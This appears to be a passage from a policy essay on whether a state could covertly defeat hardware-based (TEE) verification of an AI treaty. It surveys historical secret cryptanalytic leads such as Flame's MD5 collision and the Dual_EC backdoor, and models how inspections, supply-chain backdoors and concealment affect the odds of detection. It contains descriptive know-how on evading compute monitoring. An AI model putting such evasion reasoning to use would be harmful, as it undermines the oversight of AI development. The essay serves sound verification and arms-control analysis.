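In differential cryptanalysis, an analyst chooses pairs of messages and follows the difference between them through the cipher, which is possible without knowing the key because the key cancels out. The lookup tables inside DES change this difference, but some results are more likely than others. In one table, a particular input difference leads to the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs. By following the most likely differences through all 16 rounds, the analyst can work out parts of the key.

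*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) reports that IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the DES substitution tables to resist it. Coppersmith, one of the designers, explains that after discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design reasons secret because they would have revealed the technique, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. Some of the ideas appeared openly in 1988. Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, which puts IBM's lead over public research at 14 to 16 years.

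The date by which the method was secretly known rests on a participant's memory, but the design of DES supports it. A differential attack on the full cipher needs about 2^47 chosen messages, and outsiders had already worked out several of the design rules Coppersmith lists by studying the published tables. It is less clear how much of the lead belonged to the state, because IBM's team may have found the method first, or the NSA may have already known it for years.

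### TEMPEST: reading machines from their emissions

Electrical equipment gives off faint radio signals that can reveal the data it is processing, a problem the NSA codenamed TEMPEST. Of these cases, TEMPEST is the closest to attacks on TEEs, because the weakness is in the physical machine and not in the mathematics of a cipher.

NSA's *TEMPEST*, a declassified internal article, dates the discovery to 1943. A Bell Labs researcher testing an encryption device noticed spikes on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory and found that they revealed the message. The US Army was sceptical, so Bell's engineers set up about 80 feet from an Army code room in New York and recorded its signals for an hour. Within four hours they had recovered about 75% of the text.

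The Army warned its commanders to control the area around their code rooms but apparently forgot the problem after the war. The CIA rediscovered it in 1951, using the same model of device. By 1954 the Soviet Union was publishing interference limits far stricter for teletypewriters than for noisier industrial motors, which suggests that it also knew about the problem.

Public researchers had mentioned the risk of electromagnetic eavesdropping by 1967. In 1985, van Eck's *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* gave the first well-known open demonstration, reconstructing a computer screen's picture on an ordinary television with about $15 of extra parts. Until then, people outside government had believed that only professionals with sophisticated equipment could do this. Forty years later, the TEE.fail team overturned a very similar belief about memory buses.

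Governments were decades ahead on the principle, but their lead on any particular machine was shorter than the 42 years between 1943 and 1985. Bell Labs read a teletypewriter system, while van Eck read video displays, which offices did not have in 1943. Agencies also do not always accumulate knowledge steadily, since the United States lost this knowledge for about seven years during that period.

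### Flame: a secret method recovered from the malware

In May 2012, investigators found Flame, an espionage program that had infected computers in the Middle East, mostly in Iran. The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that the United States and Israel had built it together. Flame spread through fake Windows updates, so its code needed a valid Microsoft signature.

A digital signature covers only a hash of a file, so if two files have the same hash, a signature on one is valid for the other. Two such files are a collision. MD5, an old hash function, has a weakness that allows chosen-prefix collisions. The attacker starts with two different texts, *P* and *P*′, and computes random-looking additions *C* and *C*′ such that

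MD5(*P*, *C*, *S*) = MD5(*P*′, *C*′, *S*)

for any shared ending *S*. Fillinger and Stevens (2015), in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, explain how Flame's developers used this.

1. They found a Microsoft licensing service that still signed certificates with MD5.
2. They prepared two certificates with the same hash, one harmless and one that could sign software.
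3. Microsoft's service signed the harmless certificate, and the developers copied the signature to the other.
4. An infected computer then offered its neighbours on the local network a false Windows update, which carried a valid signature.

#### Recovering the method from half a collision

Investigators had only the certificate found with Flame, because its harmless twin is lost. But Marc Stevens, of the Dutch research institute CWI, reconstructed the part of the twin that produced the collision. MD5 processes data in blocks of 512 bits, and collision attacks rely on a small number of known differences between the blocks of the two files. Stevens's software applied each possible difference to a block from Flame's certificate to get a candidate for the missing block, then checked whether the two led to a collision. It recovered four pairs of blocks, which reduced the difference between the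 two MD5 calculations to zero step by step.

According to CWI, Stevens at first assumed that Flame used an attack he and others had published in June 2009. The recovered blocks did not match that attack or any other published chosen-prefix attack. Fillinger and Stevens later worked out most of the method. The first two blocks removed one part of the difference and allowed mostly random changes elsewhere, and the last two removed what remained.

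Flame is therefore direct proof that a developer, almost certainly a state, held an unpublished cryptanalytic technique. Nobody had to trust a memoir or a leaked budget. The proof also reveals how good the technique was. Fillinger and Stevens estimate its cost at 2^49.3 MD5 operations, or about 40,000 hours on one processor core. To finish an attempt in three days, the developers would have needed about 560 cores, which a university group could have obtained. The published attack cost about 2^44.55 operations, so Flame's was

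2^(49.3 − 44.55) ≈ 27

times as expensive. On the assumptions most favourable to Flame's developers, it still cost four times as much, though it may have run faster in practice on graphics processors. Fillinger and Stevens found "no indications at all of superior techniques."

#### How far ahead Flame's developers were

Flame's developers kept their variant of the chosen-prefix collision attack secret for at least two years, since Flame was active by 2010 and Stevens identified the method in June 2012. But other researchers had publicly demonstrated a chosen-prefix collision in 2007 and used one to forge a certificate by 2009, so the developers were ahead only if they had their attack before 2007. They built it on patterns that Chinese researchers had published in 2004 and 2005. If they took the patterns from those papers, their lead was at most about three years, and they may have had no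 lead at all.

Flame may not have contained its developers' best work. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, quoted by Network Computing, expected intelligence agencies to be very reluctant to risk exposing a new technique by putting it in malware. Fillinger and Stevens doubt that this explains why Flame used a weak method. At the time, nobody outside government was known to be able to reconstruct an attack from one certificate, and developers who feared exposure could have used free public tools, available since mid-2009. The developers may have already had a method that worked and seen no reason to replace it. A state cheating on an AI treaty could make the same choice, so discovering an unfamiliar attack in use would not prove that the state was years ahead.

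### What the Spectre and Meltdown denial proves

In January 2018 the public learned of Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let a program read data the processor is supposed to protect. Processors save time by starting instructions before checking whether those instructions are allowed. They discard the results of forbidden instructions, but traces remain in the cache, and a program can detect these traces by timing its own memory accesses.

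Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, found Meltdown and Spectre in April 2017 and told Intel on 1 June, according to the Taipei Times (2018). A team in Graz, Austria, discovered Meltdown independently. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, Fogh (2018) attributes the coincidence to years of public work by many groups, which had left the discovery ready to be made.

The White House cybersecurity coordinator, Rob Joyce, said that the NSA had not known about the Spectre and Meltdown flaws or exploited them. Joyce had run the NSA's hacking division until about a year earlier. Defense One's *How Long Did the US Government Know about Spectre and Meltdown?* (2018) quotes a further statement that the denial came with "No lawyerly caveats."

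Joyce's denial deserves some weight because he was in a position to know, could have declined to comment and left no obvious loophole. But officials have strong reasons to deny holding such a flaw, and outsiders cannot check. Joyce also told reporters, according to the NZ Herald, that the government would never put a major company like Intel at such risk by keeping a flaw open. That is hard to reconcile with EternalBlue, the Windows exploit that the NSA reportedly kept for years.

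Suppose someone starts with even odds that the NSA knew, and thinks that so firm a denial had a 90% chance of appearing if the NSA did not know and a 30% chance if it did. The probability that it knew falls to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25%.

If the second figure is 60%, the probability falls only to 40%. The denial is useful evidence, then, but well short of proof.

Lieutenant General Alan Lynn, the head of the US military's information technology agency, briefly seemed to contradict Joyce when he said that the agency had known about the flaws "for a little while". The Defense Department later explained that Lynn meant press reports of other chip flaws from May 2017. Defense One connects these with research by several people, including Mark Ermolov, who later extracted the SGX key. The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the department learned about those other flaws from the press.

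Joyce's denial covers only one US agency. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told Chinese companies about the flaws before it told the US government. A former NSA employee, quoted in HotHardware's *Intel Kept US Cyber Security Agencies In The Dark*, said Beijing almost certainly knew as a result. If so, China would have had a lead of some months over the public without discovering the flaws itself.

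### Dual_EC: outsiders catch up within months

The NSA designed Dual_EC, a generator of random numbers for encryption, and the US standards institute NIST adopted it in 2006. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. In each round the generator computes a secret number *r*, outputs most of *rQ* and derives its next internal state from *rP*. Someone who knows a number *e* such that *eQ* = *P* can calculate

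*e*(*rQ*) = *r*(*eQ*) = *rP*,

and so predict everything the generator will produce. Whoever chose *Q* could easily have chosen it to know *e*.

Shumow and Ferguson presented this attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* at a conference in August 2007. The generator omits 16 bits from each output, so the attacker must try about 65,000 possibilities. When they tested the attack with their own *Q*, 32 bytes of output were always enough to identify the internal state. They did not accuse NIST of planting a back door. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness.

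The NSA's secret lasted a little over three years, counting from June 2004, when a draft containing the full design became public, to August 2007. But *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) found that two employees at the company Certicom had discovered the attack before 21 January 2005, within about seven months of the draft's release. Niels Ferguson reported it to a standards committee in 2005.

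In 2013, six years after the public warning about Dual_EC, it was still the default in one of RSA Security's products, and dozens of other products offered it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. The mathematics was public by 2013, so the NSA's advantage then came from its influence over what people installed.

### How well the cases compare

| Case | Secret date | Public date | Gap | Source of the secret date |
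| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | GCHQ report |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | GCHQ report |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | August 1976 or earlier | November 1976 | At least 3 months | GCHQ report |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | Member of IBM's team; the design of DES |
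| TEMPEST | 1943 | 1985 | 42 years | Internal NSA article |
| Flame's MD5 method | 2010 or earlier | June 2012 | At least 2 years, but a better method was public | Flame's certificate and infection dates |
| Dual_EC weakness | June 2004 or earlier | August 2007 | At least 3 years | Public draft; press reports of NSA memos |
| Spectre and Meltdown | None known | January 2018 | None, if the denial is true | Official denial |

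An average of these gaps would mean little. The mean of the seven positive figures is about 10 years, but it falls to about 5 without TEMPEST, and three of the seven come from the same small group at GCHQ.

People remember these cases because a state was ahead of public research and the secret later came out. Cases with no lead are missing, because an agency that learns of a technique from a journal has no reason to announce it. The longest leads may be missing too, because nobody can measure a lead while the technique is still secret. These omissions bias the average lead in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell which has the larger effect.

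Open research has also grown. Hellman's colleagues warned him in the 1970s that cryptography was a waste of time because the NSA would already have found anything he could. Outsiders had little to study until DES gave them an algorithm. Today many university groups attack processors, and WireTap and Battering RAM came out on the same day. If one team would need 16 years on average to find a technique, the first of ten equally good teams working independently would find it in an average of 1.6 years. Real teams share ideas and blind spots, so the reduction would be smaller, but a lead as long as the one on differential cryptanalysis is much less likely when many teams are searching.

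*Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA* (Waters, 2010) reports that Brian Snow, a former technical director at the NSA, put the agency's lead over outsiders at "a small handful of years, on average" in 2010. Snow offered no evidence, and Shamir objected that hundreds of titles from NSA journals included nothing on public-key cryptography. IT World Canada's *Former NSA tech chief* reports that Snow also accepted that outsiders had been gaining on the agency for 20 years.

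In *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, Blaze (2008) reached a similar view from a declassified 1989 NSA paper in which both sides of an internal debate acknowledged that public expertise was growing rapidly. Blaze suspected that the agency kept a large advantage in areas that attract less civilian research, such as decoding unknown radio signals.

That distinction applies to TEEs. Researchers publish intensively on software and memory-bus attacks on Intel and AMD processors, so the GCHQ methods, Dual_EC and Spectre are the better comparisons for those attacks. They suggest that a state that has worked seriously on the problem is between zero and about five years ahead of public research. The CIA's chip research, which mostly adapted academic methods, fits the lower part of that range. For attacks inside a GPU package, where open work is scarce, TEMPEST is the better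 comparison. One case is not enough to estimate the size of the lead, but it makes a lead of ten years or more hard to rule out.

Even a short lead over public research can last for much of a server's working life. TEE.fail became public less than three years after Intel's first DDR5 servers went on sale, so a state three years ahead of university researchers would have had the method before those servers were on sale.

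## Expert estimates of what a treaty party could do undetected

A state with a three-year lead over universities would have an attack, but it would not know from that lead alone that it could use the attack without getting caught. Claim C, that a state can defeat a given verification system undetected, also depends on the inspectors. No public trial appears to have tested this claim, so the available estimates are judgements by people who study computer security and arms control.

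### RAND's five levels of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft, has the most detailed definitions of attackers' capabilities. It sorts operations into five levels of operational capacity (OC) by their staff, time and money.

| Level | Typical operation | Staff | Time | Budget up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
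| OC2 | Opportunistic effort by a professional | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

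OC4 and OC5 also include resources beyond the budget, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the top countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 for the handful of operations they care about most. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions in its analysis of how rivals might steal AI research ideas.

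These budgets are large compared with the cost of attacking a TEE. If discovering DDRop cost $300,000, as assumed earlier, the budget for one OC4 operation would cover 33 such projects, and the budget for one OC5 operation would cover more than 3,000. A state that wanted to cheat on a frontier AI treaty would probably make the effort a top priority, so OC5 is the safer assumption for the United States or China. But the phrase "years ahead" is part of RAND's definition of OC5, not a finding about any country.

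RAND also asked experts how likely a single operation at each level was to succeed with each of 38 methods. They put the chance of getting through physical hardware security at no more than 20% for OC1 to OC3, 20–40% for OC4 and 40–60% for OC5. They gave the same estimates for side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as power use and radio emissions.

These scores look low beside the university results. Nine people developed DDRop, probably for well under $1 million, which puts their resources at about OC3. The scores look low partly because RAND published them before the interposer attacks of 2025 and 2026. They also measure something harder than a laboratory demonstration. RAND's attacker is an outsider trying to steal from a company, and each score combines the chances that a weakness exists, that the attacker can reach and exploit it, and that the attacker considers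 the attempt worth the risk.

RAND's estimate of 40–60% is probably too low for a treaty host trying to break a TEE in its own building, because the host already has the machine. The figure also doesn't estimate claim C, because RAND counts an attack as a success if it brings the thief closer to the model, even if someone notices afterwards.

The scores are least reliable for OC4 and OC5, the attackers that matter here. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six who worked on information security for national security agencies and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND describes the results as a rough "center of mass" of their opinions. The experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but disagreed about OC4 and OC5, and their views on side-channel attacks varied especially widely.

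RAND lists several reasons its scores may be too low. States probably have methods the experts did not know about. Once a state has built a tool, reusing it costs far less than developing it did. Many of the national security experts also said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Their testimony is useful because they have access to secrets, but outsiders can't check it, and people who defend against states for a living may overestimate what states can do.

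### What a treaty party has that a university lacks

A government that wants to train forbidden models in secret has at least four advantages over a university laboratory.

| Advantage | How it could help a cheat | Do published attacks assume it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawful custody of the machines | Open servers and change firmware without breaking in | Mostly yes |
| Years of preparation | Make an attack reliable and rehearse it | No |
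| Leverage over vendors and foundries | Obtain keys and source code, or plant a flaw | No |
| Intelligence services | Learn how inspectors work, steal designs, recruit insiders | No |

The published attacks therefore already show what an attacker gains from custody of the hardware, and Gloria Z calls extracting keys with an interposer "relatively low-hanging fruit" for a treaty party. A treaty party would also have the other three advantages, and no attack paper indicates how much they would add.

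Some states have more leverage over chip manufacturers than others. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Taiwan's TSMC dominates the most advanced chip manufacturing, with Samsung and Intel its only competitors. The United States has the main chip designers, while Taiwan and South Korea have most of the factories. China could pressure its own designers, such as Huawei, in the same way, so American inspectors would have reason to distrust Chinese AI chips, just as Chinese inspectors would distrust Nvidia's.

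RAND's estimates mostly leave out this kind of leverage, because RAND assumes a foreign state is attacking a company. RAND warns that companies would find it much harder to protect themselves in a country whose intelligence services use state power at home. Under a treaty, the company and the intelligence service may be working together from the start.

A treaty can reduce some of these advantages, especially custody. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, and that such access can often replace technical methods that need years of development. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya goes further and assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters a data centre and every device they touch.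 Cankaya doubts that seals and tamper sensors alone will be enough against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever.

Gloria Z and Cankaya agree about the threat but propose different remedies. Gloria Z considers the security flaws of TEEs numerous but fixable and wants open chip designs that anyone can audit. Cankaya advises researchers to stop trying to build advanced chips that two rival states could both trust, and to have each side check the other's equipment instead.

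The experts' agreement about the threat is weaker evidence because they did not reach it independently. Scher advised Gloria Z and commented on Cankaya's draft, Cankaya uses RAND's levels, and Ansari relies heavily on earlier work by Petrie and Aarne. A mistake about what states can do could easily have passed from one work to the next.

### Whether invasive attacks scale

Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules would mostly alter firmware or disguise their workloads. Well-funded groups outside government could also measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. States with failure-analysis laboratories could open, probe and rewire chips.

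Ansari concludes from these tiers that invasive attacks "do not scale", because even a very capable state would lack the resources to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. Treaty hardware therefore has to retain evidence of tampering that inspectors can find later, but it does not have to be tamper-proof. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly relies on accounting, cameras and samples to reveal the diversion of nuclear material.

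#### The cost of a thousand chips

Ansari does not estimate the cost, but the 2010 rate of $350 an hour for an electron microscope gives a rough figure. If each chip took 40 hours, the microscope time would cost $14,000 per chip, or $14 million for 1,000 chips. That is somewhat more than an OC4 budget but only 1.4% of an OC5 budget. Modern circuits are much finer and many chips would be ruined, so the true cost might be ten times as high, which a top-priority operation could still afford.

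Time and skill seem to be tighter limits. A thousand weeks of work would occupy 20 workstations for about a year, each with an operator skilled enough to work on a modern processor. That is difficult but plausible for a large state, whereas doing the same work on 100,000 chips would be out of reach. Interposers avoid most of these requirements because they can be used without the laboratory and without ruining chips.

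#### The chance of escaping notice

The risk of detection supports Ansari's argument better than cost does. If each tampered machine has a 1% chance of giving the state away, and the chances are independent, the probability that 1,000 machines all escape notice is

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 0.004%. Inspectors could achieve a 1% chance per machine by examining one machine in every hundred, chosen at random, provided they always recognised tampering when they saw it.

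However, a party that cheats may not need 1,000 machines. The next table uses Gloria Z's figure of 10^15 operations per second for each GPU. The other assumptions are eight GPUs per server, a 100-day run and the same 1% chance of detection per server.

| Size of secret training run | GPUs | Servers to tamper with | Chance that all escape notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 operations | 116 | 15 | 86% |
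| 10^25 operations | 1,157 | 145 | 23% |
| 10^26 operations | 11,574 | 1,447 | 0.00005% |

The smallest run corresponds to the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, and the middle one to the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Ansari's argument works very well against a secret run of 10^26 operations but badly against one of 10^24, so a treaty with a low threshold is harder to enforce this way than one with a high threshold. To have a 95% chance of catching the smallest run, inspectors would have to examine about 18% of all servers.

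Petrie and Aarne similarly argue that the number of devices a state must compromise depends on its purpose. Stealing secret data might take one, while escaping a licensing scheme might take thousands or millions. They say a state's ability to repeat a hardware attack on that scale depends on how often a modification works, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each device takes.

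#### Stolen keys

A state that steals a key with TEE.fail has to tamper with only one machine, so this arithmetic appears not to apply. But using one identity for many machines creates a different kind of evidence. If the verifier keeps a register of chips and asks every machine for a fresh report at the same time, a hundred replies from one identity will stand out. Ansari lists inconsistencies in a chip register among the traces that could expose a state.

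The state could avoid this by collecting a separate key from each machine before the treaty takes effect, while there are no inspectors, and then removing the interposers. A later search of the racks would find little. A treaty could prevent this by accepting only machines that inspectors had tracked from the factory, but that would exclude every server already in use.

#### Back doors in the supply chain

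Ansari considers the supply chain the more serious state threat, and the arithmetic supports this. A back door added during design or manufacture is present in every chip of a production run, so nobody has to visit the servers, and the chance of going undetected does not fall as the number of servers rises. If there is a 20% chance that someone discovers the back door during the life of the treaty, the state has an 80% chance of going undetected, whether it uses 15 servers or 15,000.

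Tampering with a chip could be very difficult to discover. Cankaya cites researchers who built a hidden malicious circuit by changing only the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. The altered chip had no extra components and the same layout, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the difference. Cankaya adds that arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

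Back doors also have drawbacks for the state. It must plant them years ahead and have influence over the right company, and a single discovery exposes every machine with the same back door. Rivals can buy the same chips and study as many as they like.

RAND's experts gave OC5 attackers more than an 80% chance of getting at a target through the equipment and services it uses, but only a 20–40% chance of succeeding with a deliberate back door in the products that control access. The back door is closer to what a state cheating on a treaty would need. But this estimate, too, is for a state attacking a company it does not control, and Crypto AG shows that the task is much easier when the state controls the manufacturer.

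Hardware made specially for a treaty could have the same problem. Petrie and Aarne expect that the states under inspection would want to help design it, which would let them introduce subtle weaknesses. For example, an enclosure might resist every attack except one particular use of a laser, known only to the state that suggested the material. Petrie and Aarne admit that guarding against this with any confidence may be very difficult.

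### When cheating pays

In their threat analysis, Petrie and Aarne ask "How Secure is Secure Enough?" They answer that a system needs to make the drawbacks of cheating outweigh the benefits for most actors in most circumstances, but does not have to stop every attack.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor historical example for their argument. They say its impromptu inspections made secret violations harder, but the convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for well over a decade after joining it. The case is better evidence that a state can sustain a large violation when nobody has the right to inspect.

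Cankaya states the same idea more exactly, using a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary is a party that will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. Write *p* for the probability of getting caught, *K* for the cost of getting caught and *G* for the expected gain from cheating. The model predicts that the party will not cheat if

*pK* > *G*.

If a state would lose five times as much from exposure as it hopes to gain, any chance of getting caught above 20% should deter it. This is why Cankaya thinks covert adversaries, which lose if they are caught even once, are much cheaper to defend against than open ones, which can try as often as they like.

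In this model, claim B, that a state holds at least one unpublished attack on current TEEs, does not establish claim C. Suppose a state has a secret attack that forges attestations perfectly, but seals, power meters and interviews still give inspectors a 30% chance of exposing the scheme. Its expected loss is 0.3 × 5*G* = 1.5*G*, which is more than the gain, so it should leave the attack unused. A second state has only published attacks, but its verifier never visits and has a 2% chance of catching it. Its expected loss is 0.1*G*, so it should cheat. The inspections account for the difference, and the secret attack does not change either decision.

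Nobody can measure *K* or *G*, and both could take extreme values. A government that expected advanced AI to give it a decisive military advantage would put *G* very high. If the other parties were likely to only protest a violation, *K* would be low. If *G* exceeds *K*, no probability of detection is high enough to deter cheating. Deterrence also depends on the state's own estimate of *p*, so a good inspection system may fail to deter a state that underestimates it.

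#### Anomalies with innocent explanations

An anomaly does not by itself prove a violation. Cankaya points out that a failed check could result from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If inspectors have a 30% chance of finding something wrong, but only half of such findings would convince the other parties, the effective *p* is 15%. In the example above, the expected loss from cheating drops to 0.75*G*, which makes cheating worthwhile again.

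Faults are common in AI data centres even without tampering. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,000 GPUs, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and that confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. They suggest that a company evading domestic rules might tamper with a few devices and report them lost or otherwise unavailable for inspection. A state could do the same with the 15 servers in the smallest run above.

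Inspectors can't treat every fault as a violation, because false accusations would soon destroy the treaty. Cankaya proposes that the parties test the system in advance to learn what ordinary faults look like, and agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of either error or malice. The working paper leaves open how to design such a procedure.

### Attacks that come with their own concealment

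The 30% in the example assumes that a secret attack does not reduce the inspectors' chances of detection. A sceptic could fairly reject this assumption, because a state that spends years developing an attack may spend some of that time learning to hide it. Cankaya partly accepts this objection, since a state can build a replica of the verification system, test attacks on it in private and use only those that have proved reliable.

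Concealment also makes the 0.004% figure unreliable, because that figure was calculated as if each of the 1,000 machines were a separate chance to catch the cheat. If the inspectors' method cannot recognise the tampering, examining more machines does not help. If there is a 50% chance that the method has this blind spot, there is about a 50% chance that the tampering goes unnoticed on all 1,000 machines. American inspections missed the Soviet typewriter bugs in much this way, because the inspections shared the same blind spots.

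A secret attack on the TEE could therefore bring a state much closer to claim C, as the sceptic argues. But the state would also need a secret way to defeat the inspection, and evidence that it can break the TEE is not evidence that it can defeat the inspection.

#### Layers of detection

An inspection is harder to defeat when it has several independent parts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, describes six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work by the other parties.

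For illustration, give each layer a 30% chance of exposing a violation. All six together then catch it with probability

1 − 0.7^6 ≈ 88%.

If a secret attack defeats all three technical layers and each of the other three has a 30% chance of detecting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66%, far above the 20% needed for deterrence in the earlier example. If each has only a 5% chance, the total falls to about 14%, and the state would expect to gain by cheating.

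No one knows which figures are closer to the truth. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research on them makes substantial progress, and they call the effectiveness of the other three layers unclear. They list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of the chip layer, which includes TEEs. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend heavily on people disclosing what they know.

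#### The number of people who know

The chance of a leak depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Petrie and Aarne think a state's secret effort against a verification system could employ hundreds of specialists. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of revealing the scheme, the chance of a leak would be about 95%. For a team of 20, it would be 18%. If careful vetting cut the individual risk to 0.1%, the chance for the group of 300 would fall to 26%.

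Historical cases give mixed evidence on whether a state could keep such work secret. Crypto AG's ownership stayed secret for decades, but Snowden alone exposed programmes that had employed thousands. A state could limit its risk of exposure by having a large laboratory develop the attack without knowing its purpose and a small team install it. But training a forbidden model also takes AI researchers and data centre staff, and it would be harder to hide the purpose from them.

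#### Rehearsals and old records

Rehearsing an attack on a replica is useful only to the extent that the replica matches the real system, so inspectors who change their methods without notice or keep some of their sensors secret make it harder for the state to know that the attack will work. Cankaya also argues that the attack would have to get past every layer at every attempt, and that the state would have to make the monitoring equipment produce false records good enough to survive later checks, rather than just silence it.

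Those checks could happen years later. In Cankaya's design, network taps send the verifier short fingerprints of all the traffic entering and leaving the AI servers, and the host keeps the underlying data. The verifier can then demand a random sample of old work and have it rerun with better software than existed at the time, so a cheat must also evade detection methods invented after the work was done.

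This would matter a great deal if secret attacks on TEEs last about as long as secret software exploits. If an attack has an average life of 6.9 years and a constant risk of exposure, it has about a 77% chance of becoming public within ten years. Publication would not by itself reveal who had used the attack, because a forged attestation would still look the same as a genuine one. An archive of attestations would therefore help investigators very little, but an archive of traffic would let them test whether the declared work could have produced that traffic.
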